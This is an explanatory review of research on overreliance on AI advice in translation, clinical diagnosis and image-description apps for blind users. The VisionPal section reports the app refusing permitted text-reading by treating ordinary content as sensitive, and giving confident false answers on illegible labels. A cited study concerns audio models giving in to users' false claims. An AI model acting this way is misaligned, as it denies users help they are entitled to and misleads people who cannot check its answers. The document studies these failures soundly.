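Spanish is also one of the easier languages for an English speaker to check. Ana can see that "hospital" and the number 10 are in the translation, even if she misses "leves". In Chinese or Amharic, she could check little besides the numbers. The physicians' study covers Chinese, but its translations came from an older system.

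Ki and colleagues' study had no real neighbour who read the Spanish and acted on it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who received translations, though from Spanish into English. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish and in English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched each one. The second and third translations contained errors. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, meaning a decorated floor. The English began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes.

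Visitors with good Spanish chose just as accurately when the translation was misleading. Those with some Spanish or none did worse, but their confidence didn't fall significantly. Visitors with no Spanish also failed to notice clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted. After misleading translations led them to the wrong picture, people were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but this didn't help those who couldn't read the Spanish well.

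Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know Spanish rely too much on translations because they can't evaluate them, not because they are sure the translations are right. The task made overreliance almost inevitable, since visitors had to choose one of two pictures and couldn't ask for another translation or decline to answer. For someone who reads no Spanish, going along with the English was sensible even if they doubted it. Ana's neighbour could ask her what a strange sentence means, but "Vaya al hospital si tiene síntomas leves" is correct Spanish, so the neighbour would have no reason to ask.

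## Doctors and patients using language models in Chinese-language care

In a Chinese hospital, the patient, the doctor and the chatbot can all use Chinese, so nobody has to act on a text they cannot read. A doctor who doubts something a chatbot wrote about a patient can ask the patient. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. They found that it shortened consultations and concluded that doctors did not just adopt its output, but the evidence for the first claim is much better.

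### How the PreA trial worked

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist, who knows almost nothing about them. With PreA, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, patients first answer questions for about three and a half minutes. PreA then generates a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

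Tao and colleagues randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists came from 24 fields. For patients who hadn't used PreA, the specialists received only the patient's age and sex.

Basu (2026) confirms in a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, that it took place in Chinese-language settings. Patients could speak or type, but doctors received the report as text. Tao and colleagues compared results by age, education, income and hospital, but not by whether people spoke or typed, so the trial provides little evidence about speech. Speech plays a larger part in a Spanish study of simulated consultations.

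Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without. Doctors rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.73 for the slips showing age and sex. Basu points out that almost any report would be more helpful than such a slip, and that patients knew whether they had used PreA. The consultation times are better evidence than the ratings because they came from hospital and PreA records. But patients spent more time with PreA than doctors saved, so part of the gain came from moving work to the patients.

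### Whether doctors adopted PreA's diagnoses

Tao and colleagues reasoned that if doctors were adopting PreA's output, their notes on PreA patients should differ from their other notes. They took 576 notes from consultations with PreA and 300 from consultations without it, trained a program on two thirds of them to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the rest. The program's F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines the share of PreA notes the program found with the share of its "PreA" labels that were right, and a perfect score is 1. Tossing a coin for each note would also score about 0.57, because about two thirds of the notes came from PreA consultations.

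Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt PreA's output. It is reasonable evidence that they didn't copy its text, but the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. A doctor could still read "gastritis" there and type it in the notes.

Tao and colleagues also looked at five parts of the notes separately and found no significant differences. For diagnoses, tests and treatments, they compared only the number of items, so the count would stay the same if a doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from PreA.

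Even comparing the diagnoses themselves could fail to reveal this. If PreA led doctors to correct ten mistakes but also to give up ten correct diagnoses, their accuracy would stay the same and the two sets of notes could easily look alike.

The specialists also saw patients from all three groups, so a doctor who learned from PreA's reports to ask about family history might have started asking every patient. That would make the two sets of notes more similar even though PreA had influenced the doctor.

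In a separate analysis, experts compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes for the 576 PreA patients. The reports matched the notes on 66.7% of diagnoses, 65.8% of histories and 70.7% of tests. They differed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. When doctors wrote down a diagnosis, it therefore matched PreA's at least 92% of the time.

Such high agreement doesn't prove that doctors followed PreA, because a doctor and a chatbot will often reach the same diagnosis of a common illness independently, but it doesn't fit especially well with doctors ignoring PreA either. Researchers could test this by having PreA interview every patient but hiding the report from half the doctors, much as Penda Health in Nairobi ran its tool invisibly for some clinicians. If doctors matched PreA's diagnosis 92% of the time with the report and 90% without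 it, the report would have little influence on their diagnoses, whereas a drop to 70% without the report would mean it had a large influence.

Tao and colleagues planted no errors and, as Basu notes, did not check diagnoses against a reference standard, so researchers cannot tell which of PreA's diagnoses were wrong. When a doctor agreed with PreA's diagnosis, the doctor could have been accepting a mistake.

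Roughly three in ten diagnoses had blank notes, which makes this harder to judge. Doctors may have left more blanks when they were rushed, which is also when they might be most likely to accept a diagnosis without thinking. The experts rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the doctors' at 2.49, but this comparison included the blank notes and left out the cases where PreA and the doctor disagreed, so it can't show who was right in those cases.

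Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful or very useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. They may have used the suggestions mainly to confirm their own views, which still counts as using them.

The shorter consultations also suggest that doctors relied on PreA's reports. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report and then 76 seconds less with the patient. They probably skipped questions that PreA had already asked. This would be sensible if the report was accurate, but if PreA had failed to record an allergy, a doctor who skipped asking about allergies wouldn't find out.

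Basu argues that the similar notes are weaker evidence than a direct record of when doctors accepted, changed or rejected PreA's diagnoses. That seems right. The trial gives good evidence that PreA saves doctors time, but it doesn't show how often they accept its mistakes.

### What patients do with a chatbot's advice

The trial gives even less evidence about reliance among patients. Tao and colleagues asked patients about their attitudes, including how they felt about the consultation and whether they would use PreA again. They had also told patients to treat PreA's advice only as a reference, and the patients saw a specialist soon afterwards.

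Many Chinese patients already consult chatbots on their own. *医生被豆包们逼得坐不住了？* (人民网, 2026), an article on the website of the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, describes a notice that circulated online. It told patients who already had a diagnosis from Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, not to ask the clinic's doctors for another opinion. According to the article, patients mostly use chatbots to help them ask questions, not to replace the doctor. If so, a patient may pass the chatbot's errors on to the doctor, who then has a chance to catch them.

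Some of these errors come mixed with correct advice. The Australian university UNSW (2025) reports on an experiment in which researchers ran 384 consultations between simulated patients and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. The patients had either asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 77.3% of them correctly and recommended a correct medicine in 94.3% of consultations. But it also recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% and an inappropriate medicine in 57.8%. Someone who followed all of its advice would often get both a correct medicine and an inappropriate one. A study that recorded only whether people accepted the diagnosis would miss this. The experiment involved no real patients, so it measures how often ERNIE Bot gave bad advice but not how often people would follow it.

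A trial registered by Chen (2025), *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, could show whether advice like this changes the care people get. At one Chinese hospital, the researchers planned to send a chatbot link to half the patients who had booked online with 140 doctors. Another 70 doctors would see no patients who had been sent the link, which avoids the problem that PreA's specialists saw patients from every group. The researchers planned to compare notes, tests and prescriptions. More unnecessary tests among patients with the chatbot would suggest either that the patients had asked for the tests or that the chatbot had influenced the doctors through the patients. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, contains no results, and the plan doesn't include planted errors.

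### Rare blood diseases

Unlike the study by Tao and colleagues, two experiments with Chinese doctors recorded diagnoses both before and after the doctors saw a model's suggestions. The researchers did not deliberately add errors to the suggestions, but the models made some mistakes.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used real admission records from a hospital in Sichuan. The records and prompts were both in Chinese. They first gave seven models 158 records covering nine diseases and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses for each. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, listing the correct disease 70.3% of the time, and Doubao did worst.

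The researchers then recruited 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, and gave each doctor five cases. The doctors made a diagnosis alone, then saw a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 and answered again. Finally, they saw the model's reasoning, which the researchers translated into Chinese where necessary, and answered a third time.

Seeing the list significantly improved the diagnoses of doctors who had recently finished their residency (P = 0.01) and of more experienced doctors from other specialties (P = 0.001). The haematologists, both attendings and consultants, did not improve significantly, but they had done better to begin with. After the doctors saw the list, the four levels did not differ significantly. The less experienced doctors may still have been behind, because a group of seven is too small to rule out a sizeable gap. Adding the reasoning did not significantly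 improve diagnoses any further for the doctors as a whole.

When the correct disease was missing from the list, the odds that a doctor would fail to improve were about 46 times higher. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 6 to nearly 5,900, probably because hardly any doctors improved in these cases. Yu and colleagues call such lists "biased" and conclude that they may mislead doctors.

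The odds ratio is weak evidence of that, because it groups doctors whose diagnoses stayed the same with doctors whose diagnoses got worse. A doctor who sensibly ignored a useless list could count the same as one who gave up a correct diagnosis. A list without the right answer wouldn't be expected to help doctors find it, so much of the effect may be the absence of a benefit rather than harm.

The cases also differed in difficulty. In the first part of the study, models tended to do worse on patients whom the admitting doctors had also found difficult, so doctors might have failed to improve on those cases whatever the list contained. Showing some doctors a correct list and others a wrong one for the same patient would separate the effect of the list from the difficulty of the case.

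Doctors rated the biased lists as much less useful, but they gave these ratings after Yu and colleagues had revealed the true diagnosis. The low ratings are therefore not evidence that the doctors had spotted the errors themselves.

### Rare orthopaedic diseases

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cases in Chinese, each about a different rare disease that affects bones, joints or movement, and asked four models, also in Chinese, to diagnose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, the only Chinese model, diagnosed 27 correctly.

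Forty-two orthopaedic doctors diagnosed all 40 cases without help. Later the same day, they saw Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief explanation for each case, and diagnosed them again. Li and colleagues warned them that the suggestions might be wrong. The table gives the results by seniority, with the last row calculated from Li and colleagues' counts.

| | 27 intermediate doctors | 15 senior doctors |
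|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing Claude's suggestions | 42.2% | 58.7% |
| Correct afterwards | 68.8% | 83.3% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 287 of 1,080 | 148 of 600 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 337 | 100 |
| Claude's correct diagnoses rejected (underreliance) | 24% to 35% | 7% to 19% |

Intermediate doctors gained 26.6 percentage points and senior doctors 24.7. No group diagnosed the cases a second time without Claude, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering them. That probably wasn't the main reason, because the doctors couldn't look anything up between rounds, and doctors can rarely name a disease they don't know just by reconsidering a case.

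No doctor changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, but they had few opportunities to make that mistake by following Claude. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most doctors in both groups had already got those wrong on their own. A doctor could therefore have given up a correct diagnosis for Claude's incorrect one in at most 80 of the 1,680 pairs of answers. If a doctor replaced their own wrong diagnosis with Claude's wrong diagnosis, Li and colleagues counted both answers as wrong, so their results may miss some overreliance.

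The results show underreliance more clearly. The intermediate doctors gave 337 wrong answers in total, and they made 108 decisions about the four cases Claude got wrong. Even if all 108 were incorrect, the doctors still answered wrongly 229 of the 972 times they saw a correct diagnosis from Claude, or 24%. If none of the 108 were incorrect, the figure would be 35%. The true rates are probably nearer the lower ends of the ranges, since most doctors were also wrong on at least three of the four cases Claude got wrong.

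The two ranges don't overlap, so the less experienced doctors rejected more good advice. They may have found it harder to tell whether an unfamiliar disease fitted the case. Strict marking could also explain a little of this, because Li and colleagues counted as wrong any broader name, such as "dystonia" for primary hereditary dystonia.

Real patients would be harder to diagnose from a chatbot's suggestions than these cases, which were tidy written descriptions without the X-rays that orthopaedic doctors usually rely on. The descriptions may have made the diseases easier to recognise than they are in a clinic.

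### When researchers plant the errors

A randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician gives much clearer evidence about the effect of wrong advice. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because assignment was random, harder cases can't explain the lower scores, whereas they might explain the result in Yu and colleagues' study.

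*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians on dermatology questions taken almost entirely from English-language exam banks. Physicians gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they didn't. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), a uro-oncology trial, had 30 urologists rate two chatbots for correctness and trust, but did not measure whether they followed wrong advice.

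### Why a study in Chinese doesn't show whether language matters

The three studies of Chinese doctors varied whether people had a model's help, but not the language, so they can show what the help did for people working in Chinese. A hospital in Guilin that is considering PreA needs this evidence and doesn't need a comparison with English. But someone who has only English trials needs such a comparison to know whether the results apply in Chinese.

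Li's doctors, working in Chinese, never changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In cases where the model was wrong, Chanda's physicians gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. Language isn't the only possible explanation for this gap, because the studies used different models and covered different specialties. Li's doctors also had to name a disease, saw no citations, and were warned about errors. Chanda's physicians chose from a list of options and saw citations, and their invitations didn't mention that some answers would be wrong. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and more trials in Chinese wouldn't solve this problem.

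An experiment on language would hold these things constant:

effect of language on overreliance = share of wrong advice accepted in Chinese − share of the same wrong advice accepted in English

Researchers could adapt Rathi's bilingual design by giving doctors a random half of Li's 40 cases in Chinese and the rest in English, with full model answers, some containing planted errors. If the model answered separately in each language, any difference in its own mistakes between the two languages would also affect the result.

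The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose doctors accept 35% of wrong diagnoses in English and 50% in Chinese. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 170 decisions about wrong diagnoses in each language, and probably more if each doctor made several of them. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the model was wrong.

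The performance of a model that works entirely in Chinese can vary widely for reasons unrelated to language. Before the trial, Tao and colleagues trained a second version of PreA on recordings of 515 real consultations from Chinese clinics and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. Experts rated the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the second version's at 2.47. The second version gave no diagnosis for 30% of patients and failed to suggest needed tests for 39%, apparently because it had learned the habits of hurried doctors. If a researcher had compared that version with an English chatbot, they might have blamed the Chinese language for flaws that came from training on short consultations.

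## Spoken advice during simulated consultations in Spain

In Madrid, 13 family physicians got suggestions during simulated consultations from an assistant that transcribed the conversation and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses. The Chinese doctors had read a model's suggestions just before seeing a patient or while working through written cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro describe the Madrid experiment in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026. The Madrid physicians found the right diagnosis more often with the assistant, but they may also have repeated more of its mistakes.

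### What the doctors heard and what they read

Each doctor held 20 consultations from home in April and May 2025, wearing a headset in a quiet room. A version of GPT-4o built for live speech simulated the patients and answered the doctors' spoken questions aloud. Cusacovich and colleagues instructed the simulator to answer only what the doctor asked and never to name the disease. Doctors could request a physical examination or simple tests available in a clinic, but not scans or laboratory work.

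The assistant showed all its advice on screen. It listed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, questions the doctor might ask and examinations to consider. The doctors heard the patient and read the advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about spoken advice.

The consultations were almost certainly in Spanish, although Cusacovich and colleagues don't state the language. The doctors all worked for Madrid's regional health service, and the assistant drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines accepted by Spanish medical associations. Like the Chinese trials, the study can't show whether language affected reliance.

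Speech still made the task different from reading a written case. The suggestions changed as the conversation went on, so the doctors had no clear moment to form their own view first. The assistant also had only the information that came up in the conversation. If a doctor never asked about recent travel, for example, neither the doctor nor the assistant would have had much reason to suspect malaria, so they could easily make the same mistake independently.

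### Whether the assistant improved diagnoses

Doctors submitted up to three diagnoses for each patient, and the main measure was whether any of them was right. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, at least one diagnosis was right in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first-listed diagnosis was right 47.8% of the time without the assistant and 57.0% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took just over six minutes, about 35 seconds longer than those without it.

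Accepting a correct diagnosis anywhere in the doctor's list of three makes sense for a consultation that ends before blood tests or scans, because the doctor would use the list to decide what to test for. But the measure is lenient, because an assistant can improve the score by adding one sensible possibility to the list, even if the doctor puts the wrong disease first.

The comparison probably also overstated the assistant's benefit. Cusacovich and colleagues told doctors not to use any other aids, whether or not they had the assistant. A family doctor in Madrid can normally look up a guideline or ask a colleague, which might have helped with many of the same cases and also helped doctors catch the assistant's mistakes.

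Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 difficult cases, and nearly all of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from the hardest half. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter and 31 points in the next, hardly changed in the third, and fell by 8 points in the easiest. If this pattern is real, an assistant could do more harm than good in an ordinary clinic, where most patients are easier to diagnose than these cases.

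However, the way Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty would produce some of this pattern by itself. They classed a case as easy if doctors without the assistant usually got it right, and each case had only about three consultations without the assistant. If three doctors all got a case right partly by luck, the doctors with the assistant could only match them or do worse. Likewise, if all three happened to get a case wrong, the doctors with the assistant could only match them or do better. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test, which seems right. A better test would have separate doctors rate the cases beforehand.

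No single doctor was responsible for the gain, which stayed between 9.2 and 14.3 points whichever doctor was left out of the analysis. But the doctors had a median age of 30 and volunteered without pay to try an AI product, so they may have been unusually comfortable with one. Older doctors or doctors in another health service might respond differently.

The simulated patients are another reason for caution. Like them, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, along with the smaller GPT-4o mini, so symptoms described by a related model may have been easier for it to interpret. Real patients mumble, contradict themselves and talk over their relatives. An assistant that missed the "no" in "no chest pain" could wrongly suggest a heart attack, and such errors are more likely in a busy clinic than in a quiet room at home.

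One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. This probably didn't affect the scoring, because three independent family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and they agreed closely. Cusacovich and colleagues also published their data and code. The company tie could more easily have affected earlier decisions, such as choosing hard cases, ruling out other aids and counting three diagnoses. The researchers did not register the study in advance, so readers can't check those decisions against a dated public plan.

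### Comparing with suggestions nobody saw

The assistant also ran during unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the doctor. This was the most useful feature of the design because it let researchers count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. Kim's experiment with Theta had no such comparison.

A computer randomly assigned 120 consultations to have the assistant's suggestions hidden and 140 to have them visible. The table shows the raw counts. Its figures for right suggestions assume that the assistant was right whenever Cusacovich and colleagues did not class its main suggestion as wrong.

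| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations where the assistant was wrong | 47 | 51 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 19 (40%) | 29 (57%) |
| Consultations where the assistant was right | 73 | 89 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the right suggestion | 47 (64%) | 73 (82%) |

Doctors matched the assistant's wrong diagnosis 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% of the time when it was hidden from them. Most of the agreement was therefore probably coincidence, or came from the doctor and the assistant working from the same incomplete conversation. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a reader would probably take 57% as the overreliance rate.

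After adjustment, doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they saw them and 38.8% when they didn't:

effect of showing wrong suggestions = 55.8% − 38.8% = 17.0 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points. By the central estimate, the display was responsible for about nine of the 29 matches in the 51 consultations where doctors could see a wrong suggestion. It would be responsible for none at the low end of the interval and about 19 at the high end. The odds of matching a wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when doctors could see it, but the interval for this ratio, 0.89 to 5.19, also includes 1, which would mean no difference.

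The interval is wide because the assistant was wrong in only 98 consultations. If five of the 29 doctors' answers had gone the other way, the gap in the raw percentages would have shrunk from 16 points to 7. A study would need about 130 wrong suggestions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points. If its assistant were wrong as often as this one, that would take about 700 consultations, and probably more because each doctor contributes several. The best single estimate is still that the doctors accepted a good deal of the bad advice, and the lack of statistical significance is not evidence that they resisted it.

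Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) reported a statistically significant result in *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an earlier version submitted in June that covered the same number of doctors and consultations. The odds ratio was 1.94, with an interval from 1.11 to 3.41. They also described the consultations without the assistant as "usual-care", a label they dropped before publication. The published estimate is almost the same but more uncertain. The published version is more believable because a simple comparison of 29 out of 51 with 19 out of 47 gives a P value of about 0.10, close to the published 0.09.

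The table also suggests why the assistant could both help and mislead doctors. Showing a suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. The doctors seem to have moved towards the assistant's view without being much better at recognising when to follow it. They still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

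Seeing the assistant's suggestions may have led some doctors to give up correct diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right in 61 consultations with hidden suggestions and 79 with visible ones. Subtracting the cases where they matched a correct suggestion leaves 14 and six. In these, the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, assuming that a doctor and an assistant who were both right always counted as agreeing. When the assistant was wrong, doctors put the right disease first about 30% of the time if they couldn't see its suggestion and 12% if they could. This is weak evidence because it rests on only 20 correct diagnoses, but it suggests a more serious harm than replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. On these figures, the assistant would stop improving doctors' first diagnoses if it were right only about half the time.

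Doctors also sometimes relied too little on the advice. When they could see a correct suggestion, they did not put it first in 16 of 89 consultations (18%). Some may have listed it second or third, which would still count as a success on the main measure.

Consultations with hidden suggestions are an imperfect comparison. Doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions may have asked different questions, which would have changed the patient's answers and the assistant's next suggestions. The visible mistakes may therefore have been more or less tempting than the hidden ones. Seeing the suggestions probably had little effect on how often the assistant erred, since it was wrong in 36% of consultations when they were visible and 39% when they were hidden. Showing doctors prewritten suggestions would remove the problem but make the conversation less natural.

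The method can also only estimate how many of the 29 matches came from seeing the suggestion, perhaps nine, and can't identify which ones. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the suggestion would identify those matches, but it would interrupt the consultation.

### Hearing the same answer instead of reading it

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives some people a language model's answers aloud and others the same answers in writing, then counts how many in each group accept the wrong ones. Researchers would need that comparison to learn whether speech itself changes overreliance. The closest study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), predates chatbots like ChatGPT and used a system that answered factual questions by picking out a few words from Wikipedia.

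Each participant accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. Accepting a right answer earned a bonus of 15 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost the same amount. One group heard only the system's answer. The other groups also got a confidence score, such as "37 percent confident". Some of these groups also got the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer, and others got the whole passage around it. Each group had 75 people.

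| | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, with one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Correct decisions, with the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, with one sentence of evidence | 34% | 32% |

Listeners and readers had almost the same results when given one sentence of evidence, but listeners made significantly fewer correct decisions when given the whole passage. People who heard only the answer and its confidence score accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Reading the passage reduced that rate to 30%, but hearing the passage did not reduce it significantly.

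The passage took 30 to 40 seconds to play, about twice as long as the sentence. Nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, while over 85% of readers thought the same text was the right length. Memory could explain the difference. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), a study of how people make decisions with uncertain data, cites research in which people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it but more of a long passage when they read it.

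Being able to reread the evidence might help people catch some of the system's mistakes. For example, when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, but the evidence it gave was that 30 teams play in the National and American leagues, with 15 in each. A listener who doubts the answer can't go back over that sentence as a reader can. Even so, people tended to be misled by the same questions whether they heard or read the evidence, so its content may matter more than whether it is spoken or written.

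These results are a reasonable guide to what might happen with a chatbot, but chatbots still need to be tested directly. Chatbots often give much longer answers than the passages González and colleagues used, which could make listening even harder. But people can interrupt a modern voice assistant and ask it to repeat or explain something, which nobody could do in the experiment. The synthetic voice in the experiment also did not convey doubt through its tone. About half the people who heard only an answer said they would have liked the voice to change with the system's certainty.

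It is also unclear whether people trust a voice more than text. *Voicing Uncertainty* cites some studies in which speech raised trustworthiness and another in which people found a text-only news site more credible than an audio-only one. Even a consistent difference in trust would not show whether listeners accept more wrong answers.

Researchers have compared spoken and typed conversations with language models, but for other purposes. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed, even after the analysis adjusted for how much they said. But students chose whether to speak or type, and the debates had no right answers, so there were no wrong answers for students to accept. *How AI and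 Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, studied deference in the opposite direction, where audio models give in to users' false claims.

Kim's experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. Half the participants could hear Theta's answers and half could read them, with the same facts and mistakes in both. Deciding how closely the two versions should match is harder. If the written answer is read aloud word for word, only the medium differs, but a voice assistant would normally give a shorter answer without lists or links. Testing both a word-for-word reading and a version written for speech would separate the effect of listening from the effect of leaving things out.

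The Madrid experiment could add a third condition for doctors, in which the assistant speaks its main suggestion through the headset. Doctors might miss the suggestion, or miss what the patient was saying at the time. Researchers would need to record which suggestions the doctors heard, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a doctor who never noticed a wrong suggestion from one who considered and rejected it.

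## Image descriptions for people who cannot see the image

Blind people use apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI to read labels, check food and find their way around. These apps use multimodal models to describe a photograph and answer questions about it. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle often has only the model's answer to rely on, whereas the doctors in Madrid could compare the assistant's suggestions with what the patient had told them.

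Suppose Omar, who is blind, asks an app whether a bottle contains 100 mg or 200 mg tablets. If the app misreads the label, he can't tell by touching the bottle. Someone sending a translation they cannot read has a similar problem, but Omar may face it several times a day, and he is the one who takes the tablet. He may also never find out that the answer was wrong, so he won't learn from experience which answers to doubt.

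This makes blind and low-vision users a critical case for research on reliance. Most experiments test whether people catch mistakes that they could have caught by looking or thinking harder. Omar can't catch this mistake by thinking harder, so he has to decide whether the answer is worth checking some other way.

### Two weeks of everyday use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence and then answer follow-up questions. After each use, participants completed a short survey rating their satisfaction and trust. Eighteen participants lived in the United States, one in Canada and one in Turkey, and the quoted exchanges are in English.

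The participants made 551 diary entries. Many of their questions were harmless to get wrong, such as what kind of apple they were holding. But a wrong answer could have had serious consequences when they asked about medicine doses, allergens, whether a sausage was cooked or what a pedestrian crossing light showed.

The opening descriptions were very good, and 91.8% contained nothing false, but the answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The table covers the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo.

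| VisionPal's response | All questions | Questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Contained something false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Refused, ignored the question or failed to respond | 81 (15%) | 38 (24%) |

Excluding unanswered questions, 46% of the answers about text or graphics contained something false. The errors were often small ones, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, which sound as plausible as the truth.

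VisionPal refused to read text mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When the text was illegible, it tended to give a confident answer anyway, so its refusals didn't help people judge whether a photo was readable.

Participants still rated the app well, with averages of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys gave one of the two lowest trust ratings, and these typically came from people who had discovered a mistake by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One man asked VisionPal whether there was blue mould on his cheese and got the answer that there was none, but a friend who happened to be nearby could see it. If the man had been alone, he might well have rated that answer highly.

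False answers were much more common than low trust ratings, which suggests that people missed many of the errors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because each rating covered a whole entry, including the opening description, and some people who gave a middling rating may have had doubts.

The diary study gives a good estimate of how often people received false information, but it can't show how often they relied on it, because Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not systematically record what people did next. The researchers had also told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and beginners might be less careful.

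GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones almost certainly read labels better, which could also make people check less. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, with older captioning software, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would have said, and participants were sceptical of them. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the answers kept being right. If a new model misreads one dose in 100 instead of one in three, total harm will probably fall even if nobody checks anything, but people will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

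### Ways of checking, and what they cost

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States, 25 of them totally blind, about how they check the image descriptions they get from apps. The interviewees tested apps on familiar things, used their other senses, asked sighted people and compared apps. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) also asked the same question more than once, particularly about colours.

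| Way of checking | Example | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Try the app on something familiar | Photographing a tin whose contents the user knows | Takes time beforehand, and doesn't show whether the next answer is right |
| Use touch, smell or another sense | Feeling whether fruit is ripe | Can't reveal a printed dose or expiry date |
| Ask a sighted person | Having a friend look at the cheese | Someone has to be available, and the user gives up some privacy and independence |
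| Use another app or device | Comparing two readings of a label | Takes longer, and if the readings differ, the user still doesn't know which is right |
| Ask again or retake the photo | Asking about a colour twice | Quick, but the model may repeat its mistake |

Agreement between two apps is weaker evidence than it seems. Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used OpenAI's models, so they may make the same mistake, especially if they receive the same blurred photo.

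Knowing something about the subject also helps people catch mistakes. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 English-speaking screen-reader users in the United States for *More Than Just Access*, and one had caught a mistake in a measurement only because they knew the field. But someone who already knows the dose of a medicine has little reason to ask about it, so people tend to lack this check when they need it most.

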